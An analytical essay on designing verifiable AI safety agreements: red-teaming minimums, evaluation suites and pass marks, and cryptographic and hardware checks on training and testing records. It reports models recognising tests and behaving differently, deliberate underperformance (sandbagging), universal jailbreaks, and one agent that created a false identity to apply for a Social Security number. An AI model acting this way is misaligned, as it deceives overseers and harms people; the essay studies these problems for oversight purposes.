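The time experts need to break a model can vary widely. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two models released six months apart. Experts took ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first model, using a publicly known weakness. The second model took them more than seven hours, and they had to develop a new attack. The time also varied between developers, between kinds of dangerous request, and between open and closed models. By the time of the report, AISI had found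 universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

A requirement based on time to first success might be that a model must withstand 40 hours of expert attack. This is an outcome requirement measured in effort, and its advantage is that it describes what an attacker would face. However, a single measurement gives a very imprecise estimate. If the chance of success were the same in every hour, one success after seven hours would be consistent with a true average time to success of anywhere from about 2 to 277 hours, at 95% confidence. Five separate teams averaging seven hours would narrow the range to about 3 to 22 hours. Using five expert teams for each model would be expensive, and there may not be enough qualified people to do this for every frontier release.

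### What cheap automated testing does to a minimum in hours

FAR.AI's average costs imply that it spent about $3,700 on queries for 1,000 random trials against Grok 4.5, and about $5,000 for the same number against Gemini 3.1 Pro. At an illustrative wage of $100 an hour, 500 hours of human testing would cost $50,000. If an agreement accepted either automated or human testing, most developers would choose automated testing.

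Excluding machine hours does not fully solve the problem. A tester working by hand might make 100 attempts in an hour, about the average rate in Anthropic's public bounty, while a tester supervising automated attackers might make thousands. Two developers could therefore each declare 500 human hours when one had made 50,000 attempts and the other several million. A developer could also meet the minimum with manual testing alone, years after real attackers had moved on to better tools. A rule that gave no credit for automation would discourage one of the most useful kinds of testing, since in February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks even in the best-defended systems.

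Developers already rely on automation. OpenAI describes "intensive automated red-teaming" of GPT-5.6, but an inspector could not check whether the testing was "intensive". For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI repeated jailbreaks from earlier testing to confirm that they no longer worked, then ran new rounds with its latest automated attackers. Anthropic built an automated attacker from a version of Claude Opus 4.7 without refusal training and let it run for up to 400 turns on each task. The attacker got Opus 4.7 to complete 73% of a set of short cyber tasks, Opus 4.8 to complete 57%, and Fable 5 to complete only 5%. These percentages are easier to compare than hours spent red-teaming would be, because the attacker and tasks were the same for all three models.

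An agreement should set separate minimums for automated and human testing. The automated part would specify the attacking software, the requests and the number of queries. An inspector could rerun a random tenth of it and check whether the results roughly matched, which isn't possible with a human team's work. The human part would count only hours in which a person was designing attacks or changing them in response to results. Inspectors could check this fairly well by comparing time sheets with transcripts, though they would still have to judge whether someone who typed one instruction an hour was really working.

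### When testers may stop

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed amount of effort, such as 500 hours. Developers can plan for it and inspectors can check it, but it doesn't depend on what the testers find. If they discover a universal jailbreak in the 499th hour, the developer still meets the requirement an hour later, even if the discovery suggests there are more.

Under a second rule, testers continue until they stop finding anything new, for example until 1,000 attempts in a row have failed. This directs effort to the models that need it, but it has two loopholes. The first is the problem of repeated tests described earlier. If the true success rate is 0.3%, a developer who fixed nothing would need only about 20 series of 1,000 attempts, on average, to get one in which every attempt failed. The record must therefore show what the developer did about each finding. The second is that bad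 testers stop finding new problems sooner, so they meet the rule sooner. FAR.AI's random search would have had about a 16% chance of going 100 trials without finding a universal jailbreak in Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the expert found one in nearly half of trials.

Statisticians have worked out more careful versions of this rule for ordinary evaluations. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes software that ends a test when the estimate of a model's score is precise enough or has stopped changing. In trials on public tests, it cut the number of planned runs by 57% to 97% without affecting the scores. It requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%, because one rare success may be what the test is meant to find. It also records the reason for every stop. The calculation relies on tasks arriving in random order, so it does not suit red-teamers who choose each attack based on the last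 one. But an agreement could still require extra data when successes are rare and a record of the reasons for stopping.

The third option is to require more effort for more capable models, perhaps 200 hours for one tier and 1,000 for the next. This makes sense because a jailbreak does more harm when the model knows more. But capability seems only weakly related to how hard a model is to break. In AISI's comparison, models' scores on a difficult science test explained only about 10% of the differences in their resistance to attack. Grok 4.5 had more universal jailbreaks in random testing than its predecessor, Grok 4.3. A tiered rule would also give developers a reason to want low scores on the tests that determine the tier.

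The most practical rule would combine the three. Each tier of capability would have a fixed minimum, and every universal jailbreak would add, say, 100 hours of testing on the repaired model. The developer could release the model only after completing an extension in which nobody found another. An inspector could check the sequence from dated transcripts and the fingerprint of each version. But since each discovery would delay the release, the developer would have a strong reason to prefer testers who found nothing. The agreement should let someone else choose the testers and should require a bonus for each jailbreak they find.

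## Defining an evaluation suite and its pass mark

An evaluation suite is a fixed set of tests with its conditions, grading method and pass mark. A second laboratory can repeat an evaluation, unlike a human red team's work, which nobody can rerun exactly. If an American and a Chinese laboratory run the same suite on the same model, their scores should match within a margin stated in the agreement. Laboratories in friendly countries have already tried this and found it surprisingly hard.

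### One model, three scores

In October and November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports their results on GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems. All three gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, but the American institute measured an accuracy of 96.4%, the British 94.8% and the Singaporean 89.9%. After sharing their code and reading the transcripts together, they traced the differences to how the software extracted the final answer from the model's text and how much the model could write before being cut off. With these settings aligned, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

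With a pass mark of 90%, the model would have passed in Washington and London but failed in Singapore. The institutes could find the cause of the difference because they met every week and shared their code. A rival government might have taken the same difference as evidence of cheating.

The institutes deliberately used different prompts on SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, and got different scores without any of them making a mistake. The model scored 73.3 in Britain with basic instructions, 77.5 in Singapore with basic instructions and four examples, and 82.7 in the United States, where the testers let it reason before answering and refined their instructions.

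*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger exercise with institutes from eight countries and the European Commission. Participants tested agents, which are models that use software tools to complete multi-step tasks. Some tasks tested whether the agents would commit fraud or leak private information, and others tested whether they could solve hacking puzzles. The table combines results from both exercises with the settings an agreement would have to fix.

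| Setting | What the agreement must fix | Effect in the joint exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Fingerprint of the weights, numerical precision, active filters | Not measured separately |
| Items | Exact questions and files | A wrong file name in one puzzle spoiled 4 of 10 attempts |
| Language | Languages used, and who checks the translations | One agent behaved safely in about 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language |
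| Prompts | Full text of instructions and examples | Extra reasoning instructions lowered one agent's puzzle score from 67.5% to 62.0% |
| Tools | Software the model may use | Without its Python tool, one agent used 120 times as many tokens on a set of puzzles |
| Randomness | The "temperature" and related settings | Raising the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15 cut one agent's average puzzle score by 39% |
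| Computation per question | Reasoning effort and token limit | Doubling a limit of 2.5 million tokens brought almost no gain |
| Number of tries | How many, and how to combine them | One agent had both successes and failures on 45 of 79 puzzles |
| Elicitation | Time and methods for improving the set-up | 73.3 with basic instructions, 82.7 with refined ones |
| Grader | Grading model, its instructions, checks by people | Grading models disagreed with people on 15% to 41% of tasks |
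| Pass mark | The number, and the margin of error | At 90%, a score of 89.9% fails and 96.2% passes |

Not every setting affects the results of every test. Seah and colleagues' statistical analysis found no significant effect from changing the agents' prompts or removing individual tools. Temperature hardly affected the second agent's puzzle scores, perhaps because its other settings already limited randomness. In separate tests by the Korean institute, temperature did not significantly affect whether an agent behaved safely. Negotiators cannot tell in advance which settings will matter for a future model, so they should fix all of them.

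The grader deserves the most attention, because its errors can be larger than the differences the pass mark is supposed to detect. In one task, the user asked an agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the grading models classified the request as harmless. In others, an agent began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question. People marked this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, but some grading models passed it. An agreement has to settle such cases in writing before the test.

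### Fixed prompts and best efforts

Two laboratories are more likely to agree if they use identical prompts, but a prompt that suits one model may bring out much less of what another can do. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is the first agreed guidance from the institutes' network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). It recommends that evaluators always score answers in the same way, but decide how far to standardise prompts and settings according to what they want to learn.

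An agreement can specify every detail of a refusal test, because the test measures how the model responds to stated requests under stated conditions. A dangerous-capability test measures how much the model could help a determined attacker, who would not stick to an official prompt, so an agreement could fix the amount of effort and let each laboratory choose its own prompts. NAAIMES suggests using 70–80% of the questions to improve the set-up and keeping the other 20–30% for the final score, with a few more for initial exploration. Evaluators must not look at the final questions while adjusting the prompts, or they may end up with a set-up that works only on those questions.

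An agreement might allow each laboratory 100 hours of adjustment and one final run, then use the higher score. Passing a dangerous-capability test means scoring low, so a developer would gain from poor elicitation. Using the higher score removes much of that advantage if at least one laboratory tries hard to elicit the capability. If SQuAD2.0 had measured a dangerous capability, the American score of 82.7 would have counted.

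A model that refuses every question about pathogens gets the same low score as one that knows nothing about them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an account of industry practice, advises developers to check whether a low score reflects inability, refusal or deliberate underperformance (sandbagging). Capability tests should therefore use a version of the model without refusal training or filters, and the agreement should specify whether any remaining refusal counts as a wrong answer or triggers another attempt.

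### What 900 out of 1,000 proves

China's standard requires at least 90% acceptable answers in a sample of at least 1,000 questions. Suppose that a model gives an acceptable answer with probability p, independently for each question. The number of acceptable answers then has a mean of 1,000p and a standard deviation of

√(1,000 × p × (1 − p)),

which is about 9.5 when p is 90%. A model with a true rate of 90% will therefore often score anywhere between 880 and 920. The next table gives the chance of passing at three possible marks.

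| True rate | Pass at 885 | Pass at 900 | Pass at 916 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 33% | 3% | Under 0.1% |
| 90% | 95% | About half | 5% |
| 92% | Over 99.9% | 99% | 70% |

A sample of 1,000 questions reliably distinguishes a model at 88% from one at 92%, but a model at exactly 90% passes or fails by luck. The agreement has to specify who bears that uncertainty. If the required rate is 90% and the pass mark is 916 out of 1,000, a model that just meets the requirement will usually fail, so developers would have to aim higher. If the mark is 885, such a model will nearly always pass, but so will a third of the models at 88%. Where to set the mark is a political choice about which error is worse. Using more questions would reduce both errors.

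The table also assumes that the 1,000 questions are a random sample from a much larger set. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across all similar questions. Estimates of the second are more uncertain, so two models can differ significantly on the fixed set but not across all similar questions.

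On a test with 1,000 questions and a pass mark of 900, a model that always answers the same 900 questions well and gets the other 100 wrong will pass every time an inspector repeats the test. A model with a 90% chance of answering each question well has the same average score but will fail nearly half of the repeats. An agreement that used one fixed set of questions would treat these two models differently, so it should specify whether the pass mark applies to that set or to the whole range of questions the set represents.

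None of this provides much evidence about rare, catastrophic failures. An overall mark gives every bad answer the same weight, so a model can fail every question on one danger and still pass, as with the terrorism questions in the Chinese standard. By the 3/n bound, even a model with a perfect score could still have a failure rate of up to about 0.3%, which is far too high for catastrophic failures in a widely used model.

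A separate list of critical questions, on which one bad answer means failure, would catch a model that gives dangerous help on a single subject. It would also reject some fairly reliable models. If the list has 300 questions and a model gives a bad answer once in 1,000 tries, the model will fail the list about 26% of the time. Even with the best grading instructions described earlier, which have a 2.3% false-alarm rate, graders would wrongly mark about seven answers as bad for a model that gave no bad answers, so people would have to confirm each apparent failure before it counted.

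### The scoring rule is part of the specification

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google researchers, shows how much test results depend on what counts as a success. The researchers gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants. Each model answered every question six times. From these answers, the researchers estimated a model's chance of succeeding at least once, and its chance of succeeding every time, in 16 tries at a family, four per question.

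| What counts as success | Range across 18 models | Models scoring at least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| One try at one question | 68.7–97.8% | 12 |
| At least one success in 16 tries | 98.5–100% | 18 |
| Success in all 16 tries | 18.6–92.4% | 1 |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 86% when every try had to succeed. With a 90% pass mark, one, twelve or all eighteen models would have passed, depending on the scoring rule, which a press release might not mention. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2% on one try and 63.0% under the strictest rule. Refusals accounted for 4.4 points of its shortfall under that rule, although the questions were harmless.

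If failures were independent, a model with a 97% success rate would succeed 16 times in a row only 61% of the time. The best models did much better because many of their failures were on the same few questions. In one family of four questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, but models rarely failed the other three. A suite that included only one of those three would have missed the problem.

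These questions do not test safety, and Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least one model had already failed. The same choice of rule applies to safety tests. Someone who wants help with a weapon can ask again in different words, so a refusal test should require the model to refuse every time. A dangerous-capability test should count the model as capable if it succeeds once in several tries, because an attacker can discard the failures.

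Strict rules make scores less precise. The only model above 90% scored 92.4%, plus or minus 4.3 points, so its true score could be below the 90% pass mark. Reasoning effort can also change scores substantially. Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 35.3% at low effort to 67.6% at the highest, while GPT-6 Astra gained only 2.5 points. A developer that tested a model at high effort and then sold it at low effort could truthfully report a score that reflected performance few of its customers would get.

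Safety tests show similar drops. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, took 1,188 items from 19 public tests of dangerous behaviour, reworded them, and placed them in simulated work settings. Counting only each model's worst result on each item, instead of its average, lowered the 18 models' scores by 14 to 37 points. But rewording can change what an item tests. When a person compared a sample of the new versions with the originals, only 83% still tested the same harm.

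### Public questions, secret questions

Training on the test questions can turn a near-certain failure into a likely pass. Suppose a model's true rate is 85%, so it would almost never reach the pass mark of 900 out of 1,000. If it has memorised good answers to 400 of the questions, it needs only 500 from the other 600 and will pass nearly nine times in ten. The developer may not have intended this, because public test questions get copied across the internet and end up in pre-training data. Emmerson and colleagues left the original wording of their public items out of the final scores for this reason.

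Keeping the questions secret avoids most of the problem, but it doesn't widen the range of tasks a test covers. In summer 2026 NIST began a voluntary programme, *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, that tests models on data their developers cannot see. It covers three scientific and video tasks so far, none of them about safety. NIST publishes the results but warns against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks.

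A suite can also stop being secret the first time anyone uses it, because if the model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer receives every question. The laboratory therefore has to run the weights on neutral machines, use the confidential computing described earlier, or retire the questions after each test.

Publishing some of the questions is still worthwhile. Laboratories can use them to find errors in their software before the real test, as the three institutes did with GSM8K, and developers can see what kind of question to expect. Kelly and colleagues released 112 of their questions and kept 432 private. An agreement could likewise publish about a fifth of the suite and compare each model's scores on the two parts. If a model did far better on the public part, inspectors would have reason to suspect that its developer had trained it on the published questions, and the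 agreement could count only the private part.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test. Seah and colleagues noticed this in their two agents. Among 156 tasks in English, one agent appeared aware of the simulation in at least two cases and the other in at least five. This was partly because some tools were simulated poorly. For example, a simulated search tool for the code-sharing site GitHub did not support the site's normal search syntax.

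Those counts, between 1% and 3%, would barely change a score. But they include only cases in which the agent's text showed that it recognised the test. NAAIMES warns that a model may recognise a test without saying so, and describes measuring such silent recognition as an open research problem.

Its possible effect on a pass is easy to calculate. Suppose that a model recognises a share r of the test questions and always refuses those, and that its overall refusal rate is s. Its refusal rate on the questions it does not recognise is then

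(s − r) / (1 − r).

A model with an overall refusal rate of 95% gets the same certificate however many of the questions it recognises. If it recognises 3% of them and refuses all of those, it refuses 94.8% of the others, which is almost the same as the overall rate. If it recognises half, it refuses only 90% of the others, so its failure rate in real use is double the reported one. If it recognises 80%, it refuses only 75% of the others.

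Recognizing a test can also make a model look less safe than it is. One agent in the joint exercise created a false identity and used it to apply for a US Social Security number, while describing the task as a simulation and urging the user to behave responsibly. It might have refused if it had believed the application was real, so a failure on an unrealistic test can be as misleading as a pass.

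An agreement could require laboratories to report how often a model mentions being tested, and could void a run in which this happens in more than, say, 2% of transcripts. But developers could comply most easily by training the model not to mention its suspicions, which would remove the evidence without changing how the model behaves when it suspects a test. Realistic tasks are a better remedy, though they cost more to build. A pass would still mean only that the model behaved acceptably under test conditions, and the certificate should be worded that way.

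### What laboratories should report

Even a well-specified test is of little use to a foreign government if the report omits the settings. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The standard draws on 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society, and consists of a checklist with a three-page template for developers. A report must give the number of questions, the exact model version, the safeguards active during testing, the elicitation methods and the number of runs. If a model graded the answers, the report must state whether anyone compared its grades with those of people or other grading models. It must also give human results on the same test, or explain why that comparison was not feasible.

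Two other items on the checklist matter particularly for a treaty. The report should state which results would establish or rule out a dangerous capability, and whether the developer committed to those criteria before testing. Without that commitment, a company could raise the threshold after seeing a worrying score. The report should also state how much time was allowed for interpreting the results before release.

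An inspector can easily check most of these items, for example whether the report states the number of questions. A few need judgment, such as whether the report describes elicitation "in sufficient detail". The standard also covers only the quality of the report, so a company could meet it with a 20-question test, as long as it described the test fully.

Some details are too dangerous to publish. McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving them to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and including its statement in the report. Between rival states, a statement from the developer's own government would not be enough, for the same reason that the secret American framework would not be. Both governments would need to see the details or agree on someone else who could.

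Official guidance covers many of the same topics. In January 2026 NIST published a draft on choosing automated tests, running them and reporting the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until the end of March. NAAIMES based its guidance, completed in July, on this draft. Evaluators should record the model version, the company serving it, the temperature, the reasoning effort, the prompts and the version of the test code, and keep full logs of the answers and the grading.

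Both documents are voluntary, and they mostly tell evaluators to choose a value and justify it. Two laboratories could follow the NAAIMES guidance faithfully and still get scores of 73.3 and 82.7, although each could see why the other's score differed. A treaty would have to set the values and go beyond the guidance's scope, which excludes red-teaming, most questions specific to agents, and tests of how a model tends to behave, including the refusal tests that a safety treaty would probably rely on most. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that the network will turn to agents next. China is not among the network's ten members, so its laboratories have had no part in agreeing these practices.

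### How chemical regulators accept each other's tests

Chemical regulators solved a similar problem in 1981, when the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, adopted a binding decision on the mutual acceptance of data. If a laboratory in one member country tests a chemical according to an OECD Test Guideline and the OECD's Principles of Good Laboratory Practice, the other members must accept the data when they assess the chemical's safety. A company therefore does not have to repeat the same animal tests for every market. Several non-members, including India and Brazil, have since joined the system.

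The guideline for the standard test of short-term toxicity to fish requires the laboratory to expose at least seven fish to each of at least five concentrations of the chemical for 96 hours and count the deaths. The laboratory must also keep a control group in clean water. If more than 10% of the control fish die, the test is invalid, because something other than the chemical was probably killing the exposed fish too.

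An AI agreement could borrow the idea of a control by having each laboratory run the suite on an agreed open-weight model with a known score before testing a new model. If the result differed from the known score by more than one percentage point, the laboratory would have to correct its set-up before continuing. This check would have caught Singapore's 89.9% without anyone comparing code. It would not catch a laboratory that set up the reference test properly and then changed a setting for the real one, so inspectors would still need the logs.

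OECD members agree to accept each other's chemical safety data, but each decides for itself what to do about the results. One country can ban a chemical that another permits, even when both rely on the same fish toxicity test. The United States and China could likewise agree on how to measure a model's refusal rate before they agree on whether 90% is high enough, so that they would at least be debating the same figure. To rely on that figure, each would also need confidence in the other's laboratories. OECD countries get that confidence from national authorities that inspect the laboratories and from regular reviews of those authorities by other countries. For AI, this would mean letting Chinese officials watch American inspectors at work, and the reverse.

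## The records that show a procedure was followed

Verification depends on records that a dishonest company can falsify, and no developer will hand over its model so that a rival government can check the records. Researchers have worked on both problems. A developer can commit to its records before anyone asks to see them, and inspectors can check samples at a site where neither side can copy the other's files.

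| Clause | Records to keep | How a verifier could check them without receiving the model |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum safety fine-tuning | Safety examples, training code, order of the examples, weights saved before, during and after | Read a sample of examples; re-run the training at a neutral site that reports only whether the weights match |
| Red-teaming | Full transcripts, time sheets, login records, settings of the attacked version | Pick transcripts at random, interview the testers, and regenerate the model's replies at the neutral site |
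| Evaluation | Questions, settings, answers and grades from every run, including failed ones | Have secure hardware run the agreed test and sign the score |
| Release | Fingerprints of the released weights and a list of permitted set-ups | Compare the fingerprints with those of the tested version, then test a sample of live replies |

### Fingerprints lodged in advance

A digital fingerprint, or hash, is a short string of characters that a standard program computes from a file of any size. If a developer changes one weight in a model, the fingerprint changes completely, and nobody can feasibly create a second file with the same fingerprint. The string does not reveal the file's contents unless they are easy to guess. A developer can therefore give the verifier the fingerprint of its safety data in March, and inspectors who see the data in September can confirm that the file has not changed.

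Developers can also fingerprint records in a way that lets them reveal one without revealing the others. The developer in the earlier example would compute a fingerprint for each of its 12,000 safety demonstrations, then one for each pair of fingerprints, and so on until a single fingerprint was left. This structure is called a Merkle tree. To prove that one demonstration belongs to the lodged set, the developer would show it along with about 14 of the intermediate fingerprints, and the other 11,999 demonstrations would stay secret.

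The agreement has to specify what to lodge and when. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) proposes that developers lodge fingerprints of the model's design, training data and starting weights before training begins. For safety fine-tuning, the developer should also lodge the training code and the labels that mark which examples count as safety data. Red-teamers could lodge a fingerprint of the day's transcripts each evening, so that a company could not fabricate months of testing just before an inspection.

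All this needs only ordinary software, so an agreement could require it immediately. But a fingerprint shows only that a record existed on a certain date and has not changed since, so a false time sheet would still have a valid fingerprint.

### Re-running samples of the training

Inspectors can check a training record by repeating some of the work, a method called proof-of-learning. The developer saves the model's state at intervals and records which examples it used in between. An inspector loads one saved state, trains on the same examples in the same order, and checks whether the result matches the next saved state. Researchers soon found ways to forge records that passed this check with less computation than actual training.

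Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, make forgery harder by having the trainer submit fingerprints before a random number is generated to choose which segments the verifier will re-run. They tested this method on small models, with 100,000 to 500,000 weights, alongside a second check that only compared statistics from the training run with those of an honest run. The statistical tests they tried exposed some kinds of tampering, but only re-running detected a fabricated run that copied genuine statistics. An agreement that gave inspectors summary figures but no means of repeating the training would therefore be open to the same fraud.

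*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) reports the largest demonstration so far, on models with up to 2 billion weights. The software adds a signed record of every training step to a chain and re-runs about 1% of the steps, chosen at random. In the largest test, this slowed training by at most 19%. The records can also show whether a particular example was used, which would help establish whether a developer had trained on secret test questions. But the method assumes that the developer cannot tamper with the disguised program that signs the records. That assumption may be reasonable for an academic leaderboard, but a government would have far more resources for breaking the program.

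Safety fine-tuning is much easier to re-run than pre-training because it takes much less computation. The run in the earlier example had only 375 steps, so a 1% sample would cover about four. But the whole run took 1.8 × 10¹⁹ operations, which a cluster of 128 recent chips could repeat in about six minutes, assuming each sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. If the developer saved the training state every 25 steps, inspectors could re-run all 15 segments instead of a sample.

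Reinforcement learning requires more record-keeping because the model writes most of the training text itself. If the developer saves every attempt and its grade, inspectors can repeat the weight updates without generating the text again. Inspectors can re-run little without those files, so the agreement should require developers to keep them. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave reinforcement learning for later work.

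A developer might eventually avoid re-running by supplying a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a computation took place without revealing anything else about it. The design in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) applies to adapters, small sets of weights that a developer adds to a finished model. A proof would fail if the developer had swapped in an unapproved example, skipped a step or broken a quota, such as 50 examples for each listed risk. The main obstacle is the amount of computation that proofs require. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, one earlier system took about 250 seconds to prove a single step of adapter training on a model with 13 billion weights. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers models up to the same size, but its benchmarks use synthetic numbers instead of a real training run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues believe that a less computationally demanding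 design for pre-training could reach a deployable proof of concept in about three years, though they list 13 problems that researchers would have to solve first.

### How closely a re-run must match

Honest re-runs rarely match exactly, because computers round as they add, so the result depends on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts with 1.00, it rounds each sum back to 1.00, so the total is 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. AI chips add thousands of numbers at once, in an order that can vary with the workload and the type of chip.

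These differences can be large enough to affect a verdict. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, with all deliberate randomness switched off, and produced 80 different answers. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that one model's accuracy varied by up to nine percentage points depending on the number of requests processed together, the number of chips and the chip generation. If the pass mark were 90%, the same model could pass on one cluster and fail on another.

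One remedy is to require software that always adds numbers in the same order. Recording the random seed is not enough, because a seed controls only the deliberate randomness (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026). Such software used to be slow. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes a 2025 version that gave identical answers in 1,000 runs but added about 61.5% overhead when running the model, which another team later cut to about 34%. For training, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured an overhead of 1.6% to 8.2% on a model with 7 billion weights.

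Researchers disagree about whether exact replay is practical for frontier models. *OVIG* (2026) calls it difficult to deploy in training that developers have optimised for speed. But *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes using such software throughout training and deployment with minimal loss of performance. If one leading developer already does this for its own debugging, negotiators could reasonably ask others to do the same. The neutral site would still need the same type of chip as the developer, because results can differ between types even with this software.

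The other remedy is a numerical tolerance. Nguyen and colleagues measure how far the re-run's final weights are from the lodged ones and divide that distance by how far the weights moved during the segment. They set the limit beforehand by re-running honest segments. The full system, including the statistical check, still rejected up to 4.4% of honest runs.

A wide tolerance protects honest developers but makes cheating harder to detect. When Karvonen and colleagues accepted results from two types of chip, the range of honest results for one model became so wide that they had trouble detecting a small change in its temperature setting. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) recommends setting a separate tolerance for each source of randomness and basing the verdict on the median of several re-runs, because a single re-run can lead inspectors to reject an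 honest record or accept a false one. If a test has an agent search the live internet, inspectors can feed the recorded search results back to the agent but cannot confirm that the website ever returned them.

The agreement should therefore require developers to record the seeds, software versions, chip type and order of the examples. It should also set the tolerance and the number of re-runs. If governments negotiate the tolerance only after a failed check, each will argue for the value that suits its own company.

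### Test results signed by secure hardware

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype that tests a model without showing it to the auditor. It uses the confidential computing described earlier and runs the test in an enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose memory is encrypted. The enclave first signs a statement of exactly what software it is running, which both sides can check before they send their files. After running the test, it signs a second statement that links the fingerprints of the model and the test to the score. A public log stores this statement.

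The prototype worked, but it was slow and expensive. It ran a Llama model with 8 billion weights on 500 prompts from each of three tests, producing under two tokens a second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. An ordinary AI chip produced 202 tokens a second at $0.12 per 100,000. Schnabl and colleagues also had to compress the model to fit, and it scored 51.4% on a knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version in the ordinary set-up. They expect enclaves on AI chips to reduce the extra cost to about five times the normal cost.

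*AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a later demonstration of the general approach, in which Anthropic, AISI and the non-profit OpenMined inspected code together and then ran it on private data from more than one of them. Harack thinks companies and regulators could use the method at scale today, but shares the UN Board's doubts about state-level attackers. The signature depends on a secret key inside the chip. If an American agency obtained keys from an American manufacturer, it could sign any score it liked without China being able to tell.

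In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya tries to avoid relying on any chip that both sides must trust. Simple devices on the data centre's network cables would fingerprint all the traffic. The verifier would receive only the fingerprints, but could later require the developer to load a random sample of the original data into an isolated on-site system. Several computers from different suppliers would run the same analysis, and only a result in an agreed format would leave the building. The overview is a working draft, and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers only a schematic design for such a network device.

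The whole field has this problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that most of the hardware mechanisms best suited to treaties still need research, and that those available now are of limited use for treaties. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) reaches a similar view but points out that physical access can often replace missing technology. A first agreement might therefore have staff from both governments watch the test run on a small cluster in a guarded room, after both governments have inspected the cluster, with neither side able to take anything out.

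### Tying the tested model to the one in use

A signed score is useful only if customers get the model that was tested. If a model's weights are downloadable, anyone can compute its fingerprint and compare it with the one on the certificate. A model that runs on the company's own computers is harder to check. *Silent Updates* (2026) found no provider with a documented way for outsiders to confirm that the model answering their requests is the one described in its evaluation report. Only one of nine, Anthropic, even partly met the simpler standard of naming the exact version it had tested.

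The agreement first has to define "the model". The fingerprint of the main weights isn't enough, because a developer could leave them unchanged and add an adapter that weakens refusals. Changing the system prompt (the model's standing instructions), switching off a filter, or compressing the weights to save money could have the same effect. The definition should cover all of these, along with the sampling settings and reasoning effort.

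Companies also have good reasons to run one model in several ways, for example with compressed weights when demand is high. *CertClaim* (2026) finds that existing audits either flag honest providers who have made a permitted change or miss altered versions of the model. It proposes including the authorised set-ups in the claim and testing whether any of them explains the evidence. Under a treaty, a developer could register five set-ups and test each one, and any live reply that matched none of them would count against the developer.

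Inspectors can make that comparison from ordinary replies. In Karvonen and colleagues' method, the provider and the verifier use the same random seed, and the verifier checks each token against the one a trusted copy of the model would choose. More than 98% of tokens match when the provider is honest. With 300 tokens, the method almost perfectly distinguished the proper model from a heavily compressed one. The trusted copy would have to stay at the neutral site.

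The same method would show whether the declared model generated the replies in a red-teaming transcript, but not whether the attacks came from a human tester or another language model.

### How many records to sample

Suppose that 2% of the required records are false and inspectors choose records at random. By the formula used earlier for failed attacks, the chance of finding at least one false record among n is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, so inspectors need to check 149 records to have a 95% chance of finding one. They need roughly the same number whether the developer holds 10,000 records or 10 million, and about 140 if it holds only 1,000.

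| Share of records that are false | Sample needed if inspectors recognise every false record | Sample needed if they recognise half |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 2% | 149 | 299 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

Inspectors can find false transcripts with a smaller sample if they know where a developer would be tempted to cheat. Suppose a developer has 10,000 transcripts, 500 of them on biology, and all 200 false ones are among those 500. A random sample of six biology transcripts would have a 95% chance of including a false one. The agreement should therefore let inspectors sample each subject separately.

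The calculation also requires that the developer cannot predict the sample. The developer must submit its fingerprints before the draw, and if draws take place during training, it must not be able to tell when none are left. Liu and Sharma solve the second problem by giving every segment its own chance of selection.

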